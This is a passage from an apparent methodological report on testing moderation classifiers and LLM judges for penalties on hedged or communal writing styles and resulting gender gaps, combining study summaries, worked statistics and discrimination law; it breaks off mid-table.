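Statistics can't determine what is relevant. Cheng and colleagues counted a word as relevant to an occupation if it was unusually common in both women's and men's biographies from that occupation. This works for a word like "computer" in software engineers' biographies. In moderation, a similar test could make a penalty on hedges seem justified only because annotators had labelled too many hedged posts as violations. It is better to have people who know the rule judge both versions of each matched pair before anyone runs the model.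 If they think the versions deserve different verdicts, the pair doesn't belong in a test of strict invariance.

### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. Indirect discrimination arises when a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. A filter that penalises everyone's hedging could discriminate only indirectly.

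Section 19 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* sets out the test for indirect discrimination. The practice must put women at "a particular disadvantage" compared with men, and the woman who complains must be put at that disadvantage herself. The practice is still lawful if the organisation can show it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Keeping spam off a platform is very likely a legitimate aim. Proportionality is harder to show if another filter would catch as much spam without penalising hedges.

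A style penalty doesn't meet this test by itself, because the test compares women with men. The section sets no minimum disadvantage, so a gap of 0.6 percentage points may or may not be enough. Since January 2024, section 19A has also covered people who don't share the characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage. A man who hedges could rely on section 19A, but only if the practice also puts women at a particular disadvantage.

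A 2004 EU directive sets a similar test for sex discrimination in goods and services, but it does not apply to "the content of media or advertising", according to the European Parliament's *Equal treatment between women and men*. A platform might argue that moderation is a decision about media content, while a user might argue that the platform provides a service to the people who post.

The closest ruling concerns job advertisements. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The algorithm mainly showed women "typically female professions", and the Institute said Meta should have monitored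 and adjusted it, as Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The case didn't concern how people write, but it does suggest that a company can't excuse a gap between groups by saying that its algorithm produced it without being instructed to.

### When the platform does not know authors' gender

All the group criteria require knowing the author's gender, and platforms often don't. Most users of the Google product did not share their demographic details, so Beutel and colleagues measured error rates on a small group who did. LinkedIn invites members to share such details through a programme called Self-ID, and more than 10 million had shared some by 2023. People who volunteer their details may write differently from those who don't, so an investigator should at least compare how often each group hedges.

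Guessing authors' gender from their wording can greatly exaggerate the gap in wrongful flags between women and men. If a program labelled every hedged post as a woman's and every other post as a man's, the filter that wrongly flags 10% of hedged posts and 4% of unhedged ones would appear to have a gender gap of 6 points, ten times the true gap of 0.6. A real program would make less extreme mistakes, but they would tend to exaggerate the gap too.

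Random errors shrink the measured gap instead. If 10% of authors have the wrong gender recorded, regardless of how they write, and the groups are the same size, a true gap of 0.6 points is measured as 0.48, or 80% of its true value. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for this by dividing by 0.8. LinkedIn's engineers propose using the same principle to protect privacy, by adding a known amount of noise to the gender records so that no one can trust an individual entry, and then correcting the group comparison for it.

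If no gender data exists, the investigator can still test style invariance and use the rule derived above to estimate the possible gap between groups. With a style penalty of 6 points and a hedging difference of 2 to 10 points, the gap would be 0.12 to 0.6 points. This is only an estimate, because the hedging difference would have to come from other platforms or from volunteers.

### Putting the choice in writing

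Before running any test, the investigator should record the criteria together with the largest difference that they will tolerate. In a big enough sample even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, which is why Meding and Hagendorff recommend judging the size of an effect as well. For a promotion filter, the record might read:

We will test the filter at its live threshold. Our main criterion is style invariance, meaning that the filter should flag hedged versions at most one percentage point more often than direct versions. We will also compare false positive rates for women and men who have stated their gender, and will tolerate a gap of up to one percentage point. We will publish flag rates and precision but will not base our verdict on them.

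If matched pairs confirmed the 6-point penalty in the second example, that filter would fail the main criterion but pass the comparison between women and men. The investigator would then have to report both that the filter penalises hedging and that the penalty has little effect on women as a group.

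## Testing a model with matched pairs of texts

The most direct way to find a style penalty is to give the model the same post twice, once direct and once hedged, and see whether its decision changes. An outsider can do this with any system that accepts text and returns a score or decision. The hard part is rewriting the post without changing more than its style.

### Building the pairs

The investigator starts with real posts that the chosen decision covers. People who know the rule pick out the acceptable ones, so every flag in the test is a mistake. The rewriter should add hedges to some direct posts and remove them from other posts that already contain them. If the hedged version were always the edited one, a model that reacted to clumsy editing would seem to penalise hedging.

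Because style matters only near the threshold, it makes sense to include extra posts that score close to it, but the investigator then has to correct for those extra posts when estimating the overall penalty. If 2% of acceptable posts score that close and the penalty among them is 5 percentage points, the penalty across all acceptable posts may be only 0.1 percentage points.

Each rewrite should change one feature. The direct bakery post could produce these versions:

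| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Direct | Fenn's is the best bakery in Leeds. Go on Saturday and get the rye. |
| Hedged | I think Fenn's is the best bakery in Leeds. Go on Saturday and get the rye. |
| Communal | Fenn's is the best bakery in Leeds. Let's all go on Saturday and get the rye. |
| Control | Fenn's is the best bakery in Leeds. Go there on Saturday and get the rye loaf. |

The control adds two words, as the hedged and communal versions do, but it doesn't soften the claim or mention a group. If it raises the score as much as "I think" does, the model is probably reacting to the added length or to the edit itself. Relational persuasion needs a different control because "My sister took me there" adds a fact. Its control should add a fact too, such as "the 38 bus stops outside".

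*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) used a control like this to test moderation. The researchers put a short phrase in front of each of 5,000 harmless comments, changing only the words that named a topic. They compared the false positive rate for each phrase with the rate for a neutral phrase. Changing the topic words alone could shift the models' decisions. The study did not test style, but researchers could reuse its design with hedges in place of topics.

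An LLM can produce hundreds of rewrites cheaply, but it may also correct the grammar or make the tone more cheerful. To deal with this, *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, has the LLM hedge a direct post and then remove the hedges from its own version. If the LLM changed only the hedges, the final text should score about the same as the original. The investigator compares the two rewrites with each other because both contain the LLM's unintended edits, which largely cancel out.

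Finally, several people read each pair without knowing the purpose of the test. They judge whether the two versions make the same claim and deserve the same moderation decision, and whether a real person might have posted each one. The investigator drops any pair that fails one of these checks.

### Counting changed decisions

The model should score each version separately, using the platform's live threshold and, if the model is an LLM, the platform's own prompt. LLMs can give different answers to the same text, so the investigator also submits some texts twice to see how often the decision changes by chance.

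Suppose the test has 500 pairs. The model flags 40 posts only when they are hedged and 15 only when they are direct.

| | Flags direct version | Leaves direct version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags hedged version | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Leaves hedged version | 15 | 415 | 430 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The model flags 14% of the hedged versions and 9% of the direct ones, a style penalty of 5 percentage points. The 445 pairs with the same decision on both versions reveal nothing about the direction of a penalty. If style made no difference, the other 55 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b = 40 and c = 15, the statistic is

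(b − c)² / (b + c) = 25² / 55 = 11.4

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance in about 5% of tests, and a value above 11.4 in fewer than one in a thousand. Many researchers use a slightly more cautious version, (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), which gives 10.5 here and leads to the same conclusion.

The statistic shows that a penalty probably exists, but not how large it is. For that, the investigator needs a confidence interval. With n pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

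(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here runs from 2.1 to 7.9 points. If the investigator had decided in advance to tolerate one point, the model would fail, because even the bottom of the interval is higher.

Analysing the results as 500 hedged posts and 500 unrelated direct posts would reduce the equivalent statistic to 6.1, because differences between the posts would add noise that pairing removes. Counting ten rewrites of one post as ten independent pairs is the opposite mistake, and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

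Detecting a small penalty requires many more pairs. If style changes 11% of decisions and the true penalty is 5 percentage points, about 340 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it. If style changes 5% of decisions and the penalty is 1 percentage point, the same chance requires about 3,900 pairs.

The investigator should also report how many decisions changed in either direction, here 55 out of 500, or 11%. If a model flagged 40 acceptable posts only when hedged and another 40 only when direct, the net penalty would be zero, even though wording decided the outcome for all 80. Some hedges may make a flag less likely and others more likely, or the model may be erratic.

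These tests do not measure a difference between women and men. If their use of hedges differed by 5 points, the penalty in this example would produce a gap of only 0.25 points between the two groups.

### Hedged answers in job interviews

Kharchenko and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their study of simulated job interviews. They collected 100 questions from hiring sites and wrote a strong answer to each. GPT-4o then varied the style of the answers, and the researchers checked by hand that the content matched. Each interview used ten random questions. Seven models each graded 20 hedged and 20 confident interviews.

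Every model gave hedged answers lower scores than confident ones. The overall means were 2.61 for hedged answers and 3.28 for confident ones. The study's software included a cutoff for advancing a candidate, set at 3.0, which falls between the two means.

Larger models did not do better. The gap was 0.55 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 1.30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion.

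Some of the gap may come from differences in content, despite the manual checks. When asked about juggling several projects, both candidates describe prioritising by urgency and keeping track of deadlines, but only the confident one mentions using "task management tools". The prompt included depth as a grading criterion, and an answer that names a method is arguably deeper. The models' explanations of their hiring decisions cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko's team took these similar rates as a sign that the two versions were equally detailed, but the difference between the rates might also reflect pairs like this one.

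For comparison, the researchers also left out articles such as "the", as some learners of English do. This changed the scores significantly in only four of the seven models, so not every model reacted to every departure from standard wording.

#### Attempts to remove the penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues tried three corrections. They first told the model not to let hedging affect the score. They then added examples of equivalent answers and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Finally, they retrained the models to treat confident and hedged versions of an answer alike. The table gives the remaining gap between the two.

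| Model | No correction | Instruction | Instruction, examples and reasoning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
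| Average | 0.666 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.228 |

Telling models to ignore hedges narrowed the gap on average but widened it in some, so a platform can't assume that this instruction will work on its own model. Retraining cut the gap by about 59% in the five models the team could retrain, from a starting average of 0.551. The 65.8% figure is higher because it compares those five models after retraining with the original average for all seven.

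A smaller gap does not prove that the grading improved. The formula that guided the retraining penalised differences between the two versions' scores, between the probabilities the model gave each rating, and between its internal representations of the two answers. It also penalised high scores but did not reward the model for telling a good answer from a bad one, so a model that gave every candidate the same low grade would have incurred little penalty. Anyone copying the method should also test accuracy.

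The study covers only software engineering, and the paper acknowledges that its models were smaller than many in commercial use. For moderation, the result is most relevant to an LLM that scores posts for quality, because it might also be prompted to assess clarity and depth.

### Hedged answers and LLM judges

Penalising hedges is harder to justify when an LLM judge marks answers against a reference than when an interviewer does it, because the answer is right or wrong however it is phrased. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced a benchmark, EMBER, to test whether LLM judges penalise hedges, though the models it tested are now old. GPT-4o added common expressions of uncertainty to existing answers, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural.

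Hedging lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on correct answers by GPT-4 by 47 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 19, but raised GPT-4-turbo's by 2. On incorrect answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, but only because it called most hedged answers wrong.

Human judges' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% on plain answers to 87.0% on hedged ones. Only three people judged each version of 100 answers, so the test could have missed human judges penalising hedging by a few points.

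Many of the hedges in EMBER were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", so a post that says "I think" might fare better. Expressions of certainty also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the same correct answers by 4.9 points. Since plain wording did better than both, a moderation test that compared hedged posts only with emphatic ones would understate the penalty for hedging.

The task format also made a large difference. Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points when it marked one answer against a reference. Its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0% when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer without a reference, and only the right answer was hedged. A moderation classifier usually judges one post against a rule, which is closer to the first task, whereas ranking posts by quality is closer to the second.

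#### Tests from 2026

No one seems to have published a matched-pair test of hedging on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which mostly tested models from 2025 and earlier. The researchers started with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. They used an LLM to make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive, then counted how often an LLM judge's previously correct verdict changed.

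| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained specifically as a judge | 68.4% |

The newer general-purpose models were much more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even their low figures may overstate the effect, because a judge model's verdicts also change for no clear reason. Across all twelve kinds of bias in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias.

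This design can't separate a penalty for hedging from a reward for assertiveness, because both answers changed at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has the same limitation, since it compares assertive wrong answers with hedged right ones.

The judging method also affects the result. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer sound more confident moved the probability of a favourable verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline method, by at most 2 points under the most resistant of the three methods tested, and by 8 to 14 points under the least resistant. A platform's model therefore needs testing with the platform's own prompt, because results for the same model with another prompt may not apply.

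#### Formatting and length

Other features of style can have larger effects than any of these. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The style score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. The length score is the same calculation for longer and shorter answers.

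| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, so readability explains little of the models' preference for markdown.

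Soumik's results show how a test of hedging could go wrong, though the study did not include one. If the LLM that rewrites the posts adds bullet points to the direct versions, the judge's bias towards formatting would look like a penalty on hedging. But hedged versions are usually longer, so a bias towards longer texts could hide a real penalty that only a control of equal length would reveal.

### Requests in women's and men's styles

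Whereas Kharchenko's team varied one feature, Van Koevering and Field varied several at once to see how models respond to a whole style. Of their 427 requests for writing help, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote the requests in a women's style, which added hedges, tag questions, words such as "we" and adjectives such as "lovely", and in a men's style, which avoided these features.

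The four models tested, all now old, generally used shorter words and wrote easier-to-read emails and job applications in response to requests in the women's style. On a formality scale based on the balance of noun-like and verb-like words, GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for the women's style and 63.1 for the men's. The evidence for resignation letters is weaker, as expected with only 27 requests.

The researchers also signed texts in each style with men's and women's names. The names had almost no effect of their own and did not change the effect of style.

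They then examined the internal activity of a small Llama model. A simple classifier using this activity identified a request's style 98.8% of the time, but the gender of the name at most 71.7% of the time. The styles differ throughout the text while the names differ by one word, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the model treats style as a sign of gender.

The replies to the two styles did not differ significantly in politeness, although the requests in the women's style were far more polite, so the models did not simply copy the manner of the request. The replies also did not differ significantly in "clout", a score for language that sounds confident and authoritative. In a small follow-up, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own replies and called 67 pairs a tie. It judged the writer of the reply to the men's-style request more competent 25 times, against 11 for the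 women's style.

#### Were the pairs well matched?

People who checked 60 of the rewrites agreed that 57 kept the original task. A separate group rated how realistic the requests seemed on a scale of 1 to 5. Real requests averaged 4.37 and rewrites in the men's style 4.33, but those in the women's style averaged only 3.35. Some of the effect may therefore be the models' response to odd writing. In one example, the original request asks for a better cover letter for a sailing instructor and doesn't mention the instructor's gender. The women's-style version adds an instruction to focus on "bringing out her passion for the water and sailing", which changes both the task and the information about gender.

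The study also applies only indirectly to moderation, because it measured what models wrote, not how they scored a text, and a chatty request may reasonably get a chatty reply. Its design is most useful for moderation when a platform's model receives the author's name along with the post. An investigator can then pair each style with a man's and a woman's name, as this study did, and check whether the model penalises hedges more under the woman's name.

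### The wording of job advertisements

A recruitment study comes closer to finding a penalty that depends on gender, but it varied the style of the advertisement, not that of the applicant. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 advertisements in agentic language and 20 in communal language. Six small open models then acted as recruiters and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles differed only in whether they were labelled "male" or "female".

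| Candidate | Agentic advertisements | Communal advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.) The difference was statistically significant for women but not for men, so Kitahara and Yamaguchi concluded that agentic language lowers only women's scores. That doesn't quite follow, because they tested women and men separately, and a significant result for one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. The study also had no neutral advertisements. Women scored almost as high as men for the agentic jobs and higher than men for the communal ones, so communal language could equally have raised women's scores.

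The advertisements also described different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator. When the researchers hid the job titles, the difference for women was still 0.69. When they showed only the titles, the difference was no longer significant. The descriptions therefore caused the difference, but descriptions of care work and sales work differ in more than tone. When the models played job seekers and rated their interest, women's scores were almost the same for both kinds of advertisement.

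We can infer very little from this about how a classifier would treat a hedged post. But it suggests that a model can respond to a combination of style and stated gender, which a test that leaves out the author's profile would miss.

### When a hedge changes the meaning

The main objection to all these tests is that hedges carry information. If a writer says "I think" because she is unsure, a lower score for the hedged version may reflect a real difference in what the two texts claim.

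LLMs' answers provide some support for this. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. A judge with no other information about an answer would therefore be right to lower its score for a hedge. But hedging was a weak sign of error. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a rule based on how confident the wording was would identify the wrong one only about 56% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges in people's posts may be more or less informative, and they often express tact instead of doubt.

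The objection is strongest against the interview study. The examples in the debiasing prompt treat "I know how to use Python and SQL" as equivalent to "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL". Many employers would disagree and could reasonably prefer the first candidate. The 0.666-point gap is therefore probably a mixture of bias and fair assessment, and the study can't show how much of it comes from each.

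This objection is much weaker against EMBER, where judges had to decide whether an answer matched a reference. "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" is still the right answer to a question about the capital of France. The human judges accepted such hedged answers as correct, but Llama-3-8B often did not.

Hedging changes a text's meaning, which can justify ranking it lower where a moderation rule rewards certainty, but rarely justifies removing it. If a promotion filter flags "I think Fenn's is the best bakery in Leeds" more often than "Fenn's is the best bakery in Leeds", the change in meaning can't justify the difference, because the hedged post claims less.

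## Comparing results for real posts across platforms and languages

Matched pairs can show that a model penalises hedging, but not whether women's posts fare worse than men's on a real platform. Finding that out requires comparing what happened to real posts by women and men. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, and most published ones lack something important.

### What a fair comparison needs

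As in the study of style, authors' gender has to come from what they have said about themselves, not from their wording.

The investigator also needs each post judged by people who don't know the platform's decision or the author's gender. If the platform's own decisions count as correct, its false positive rate is zero by definition. Labels from published datasets are better but imperfect. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and reread a sample of texts that were labelled harmless but that the services had flagged. The researchers judged 2% to 13% of these texts hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

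The same people should judge women's and men's posts. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) found that women wanted slightly more comments removed than men did, even when both groups read the same comments. If women judged only women's posts and men only men's, this difference between the judges would look like a difference in how women and men post.

Account type alone can create a gap between women and men. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 6% of acceptable posts from new accounts and 2% from older ones, regardless of the author's gender. If half of women's acceptable posts and a quarter of men's come from new accounts, the false positive rates are 4% for women and 3% for men. Topic can create a gap in the same way, so the investigator should compare women and men within each topic and account type.

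A higher removal rate may also reflect more rule-breaking. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that moderators and bots removed content from throwaway accounts more often than from identified ones. One of the researchers reviewed 48 removed items from throwaway accounts and agreed that every one broke a rule. This is weak evidence of fairness, because even if 6% of removals were wrong, a sample of 48 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty.

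Comparing removal rates without accounting for how many posts break the rules can also hide bias. If 4% of women's posts and 8% of men's break a rule, and the platform removes 8% of each, at least half of the removals of women's posts are mistakes.

Some controls distort the comparison. If a filter has penalised hedging for years, people who hedge will have more strikes on their accounts, so comparing only accounts with equal strikes would hide part of the penalty. Controlling for hedging itself would remove the effect that the claim is about. That control is useful only as a second step, because if the gap then shrinks, style may explain part of it.

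Finally, the investigator has to collect posts before they disappear. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a snapshot of every public tweet from one day in September 2022, captured ten minutes after posting. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of the tweets in eight languages, and five months later the researchers checked which were still online. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, a rate only slightly higher than for other tweets.

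Many of the missing tweets had probably disappeared for other reasons, such as users deleting them. Account suspensions, which are certainly the platform's doing, explained the loss of only 8.6% of hateful tweets. If women delete their posts more often than men, outside auditors could mistake these deletions for moderation. Tonneau and colleagues did not record users' gender, but researchers could repeat their design with users who state their gender, on any platform that still allows such access.

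No published study of a live moderation system seems to combine self-reported gender, independent labels and these controls. The largest study with self-reported gender is about emotion recognition, not moderation.

### More errors on men's posts

In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Ivan Smirnov and colleagues analysed 1,711,514 English posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The posts came from 146,883 users who had given their gender as female or male. The researchers treated the mood tag each user chose as the correct answer, so the results did not depend on annotators' guesses.

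The team tested 18 tools: six trained classifiers, three methods based on word lists, and nine LLMs. They measured each tool's errors for 16 moods, five broader emotions and two sentiments (positive and negative), for a total of 414 combinations of tool and category. A valence error meant labelling a negative post positive or the reverse. A salience error meant labelling an emotional post neutral.

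The researchers had registered their plan for the nine non-LLM tools. The table shows how often these tools made significantly more valence errors on one group's posts.

| Level of analysis | Comparisons | More errors for men | More errors for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Emotion | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Mood | 144 | 115 | 0 |

All nine LLMs also made more errors on men's posts. That part of the study was exploratory and covered only fairly small open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

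Such errors can distort research that counts emotional posts. Suppose a tool misses 30% of women's sad posts and 37% of men's. If women and men are sad equally often, the tool will find about 11% more sadness among women (0.70 / 0.63). Smirnov and colleagues calculated this distortion for each tool and mood. It exceeded 10% in nearly half the cases and reached about 50% in the worst.

People made the same kind of error with another dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of events, each labelled with the emotion its writer had felt. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and chose from seven emotions. They were wrong about 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. The majority answer was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

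The researchers suspect that annotators misread men's posts and that classifiers learn to do the same from the annotators' labels. But men may also express feelings less openly, or choose mood tags that match their words less closely. In either case, even an excellent reader would make more errors on men's posts.

This is the strongest evidence against assuming that classifiers always work worse for women, but it has little bearing on moderation because feeling angry doesn't break any rule. Although a tool that overlooks distress may deny men support, they may benefit from a filter that overlooks anger, since more of their abuse may stay online.

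### Complaints, toxicity scores and reclaimed slurs

In *Whose voices are heard?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied 124 subreddits (Reddit's discussion groups) for women, men or gender minorities, labelling 1,535 posts by hand and another 6,613 with a classifier. Women's communities were the most likely to report bans and removals, and their complaints about moderation rose fastest over time. Gender minorities more often raised general concerns about moderation.

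These are counts of complaints, so they don't show how often moderators removed women's posts or whether the removals were wrong. Women may face more removals, discuss them more readily, or both. Reddit uses volunteer moderators as well as bots, so a complaint there may not involve a classifier.

Results from studies of classifiers are also inconsistent. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained BERT on one set of labelled tweets, and it marked 71% of feminine tweets and 63% of masculine ones as offensive, but 1% of feminine tweets and 3% of masculine ones as hateful. After training on data balanced by gender and dialect, the model marked about 71% of both groups as offensive, so the gap closed only because it flagged more masculine tweets. The original gap may partly reflect writing style, because the researchers inferred gender from the text.

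Huang and colleagues inferred gender from profile photos and compared each classifier's false positive rates for women and men. They added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. Because the overall rate lies between the rates for women and men, this sum equals the gap between them. On English tweets, three of the four classifiers had a gap of about 5.5 percentage points. The fourth had a gap of 0.9 points but was only slightly better than guessing. The measure discards the sign of the gap, so the results don't show which group had the higher false positive rate.

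Comparing only women and men also leaves out non-binary people. In *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) grouped Twitter users by the pronouns in their profiles and scored nearly 3.9 million of their tweets with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

| Pronouns in profile | Tweets scoring above 0.9 | Tweets containing profanity |
|---|---|---|
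| She | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| He | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| They | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| He/they/xe | 5.9% | 14.2% |

Men's tweets scored slightly higher for toxicity than women's, and tweets by users with non-binary pronouns scored highest, although these users swore less. The order of the groups is more reliable than the reported levels, because elsewhere the paper puts the share of highly toxic tweets below 1% for every group. No one labelled the tweets, so the study can't show how many of the high scores were mistakes.

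*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) later examined one likely cause, slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The researchers inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs into each of 109 tweets by non-binary users. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4% if the author did not. The correct label for the same words therefore depends on who wrote them, which a classifier often can't determine from the text alone.

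Sometimes the wording shows that the writer belongs to the group being discussed, as "us" does in "some of us are actually really dumb". The annotators agreed that 464 of the texts contained such a signal, and almost none of these were harmful. The researchers tested five models, all now old, and at best 19% of a model's flags on these texts were correct. The published figures imply that Llama 2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. That share fell to roughly 15% when the prompt stated that the writer belonged to the group and included worked examples.

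The models failed to treat "us" as a sign of solidarity, which is a useful warning about communal language. But the researchers had chosen tweets that Detoxify already scored as highly toxic, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary posts by the same people, and even weaker evidence about "us" in a post without a slur.

### Separating topic and images from rhetoric

A classifier can react to a post's topic, a word in it or an attached photo, and none of these reactions penalises how the writer persuades. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial moderation services by sending them more than five million queries, using four datasets. The false positive rates in the table show how much the results depend on the material.

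| Service | Machine-written statements about minorities | Long news comments | Short social media posts | Posts implying stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

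Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in one dataset and 42.3% in another. If women wrote more long comments and men more short posts, such a service could wrongly flag one group far more often than the other without responding to anything typical of women's or men's style.

The audit concerned the people mentioned in texts. It covered eight groups, and the services were generally most accurate on texts about women. Replacing a term for men with one for women raised the scores only slightly, while terms for gay people raised them much more.

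The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made harmless texts more likely to be flagged. Positive words such as "brave", "health" and "respect" made hateful texts less likely to be flagged, and the researchers attributed 4% to 9% of the missed hate they reviewed to positive terms. This indirectly supports the prediction that warm wording lowers a toxicity score, which would benefit communal persuasion.

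Few outsiders can afford millions of queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which texts to send. It trains two small models that both reproduce the classifier's answers so far, one implying the largest possible gap between groups and the other the smallest. It then sends the texts on which the two models disagree most. In a test on a hate speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling.

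That test measured the gap as a difference in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random rule-breaking post above a random acceptable one. Two groups can have the same AUC but different false positive rates at the threshold a platform uses, so anyone studying wrongful flags would have to adapt the method. The method also requires knowing each post's correct label and its author's group, which are usually the hardest data to get.

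#### Women's bodies and women's health

Some of the best-known complaints about moderation concern images. According to The Story Exchange, Guardian journalists tested Microsoft's image classifier on a photo of two women in underwear and a photo of men in underwear. It rated the women's photo 96% likely to be "racy", the men's 14%, and a photo of a pregnant woman's belly 90%. When the journalists posted the two underwear photos on LinkedIn, the women's photo received 8 views in an hour and the men's received 655.

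The scores suggest that the tool treated women's bodies as more sexual than men's, although two photos can also differ in pose, lighting and clothing. The difference in views is weaker evidence, because with only one post per photo we can't separate the classifier's effect from readers' interest or chance. We can't infer from either result how a text model treats hedges.

In 2022 the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US campaign group, reported that Facebook had rejected advertisements from all 60 of the women's health businesses it surveyed. The figure counts businesses with at least one rejection, so it doesn't give the share of advertisements that Facebook rejected. The rejections may also reflect the topic of the advertisements rather than their wording, because a rule against adult products could produce them.

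An investigator can separate the effects of topic and style by varying both. The figures below are invented false positive rates for a filter that reacts to both.

| Topic | Direct | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 2% | 3% |
| Menopause | 12% | 13% |

The topic adds ten percentage points to the filter's false positive rate, and the hedge adds one. If women wrote most of the posts about menopause, they would have a higher false positive rate than men, and nearly all of the difference would come from the topic. Retraining the filter to ignore hedges would barely help them. The investigator should also check whether the penalty on hedges is larger for some topics, a possibility this example leaves out.

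### Languages other than English

Classifiers can be far less accurate in other languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on cases that native speakers of eleven languages had written or checked in their own language. Some cases were harmless but resembled hate, such as replies that quote an insult in order to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows some results for two guard models, which are LLMs trained to screen text for safety.

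| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
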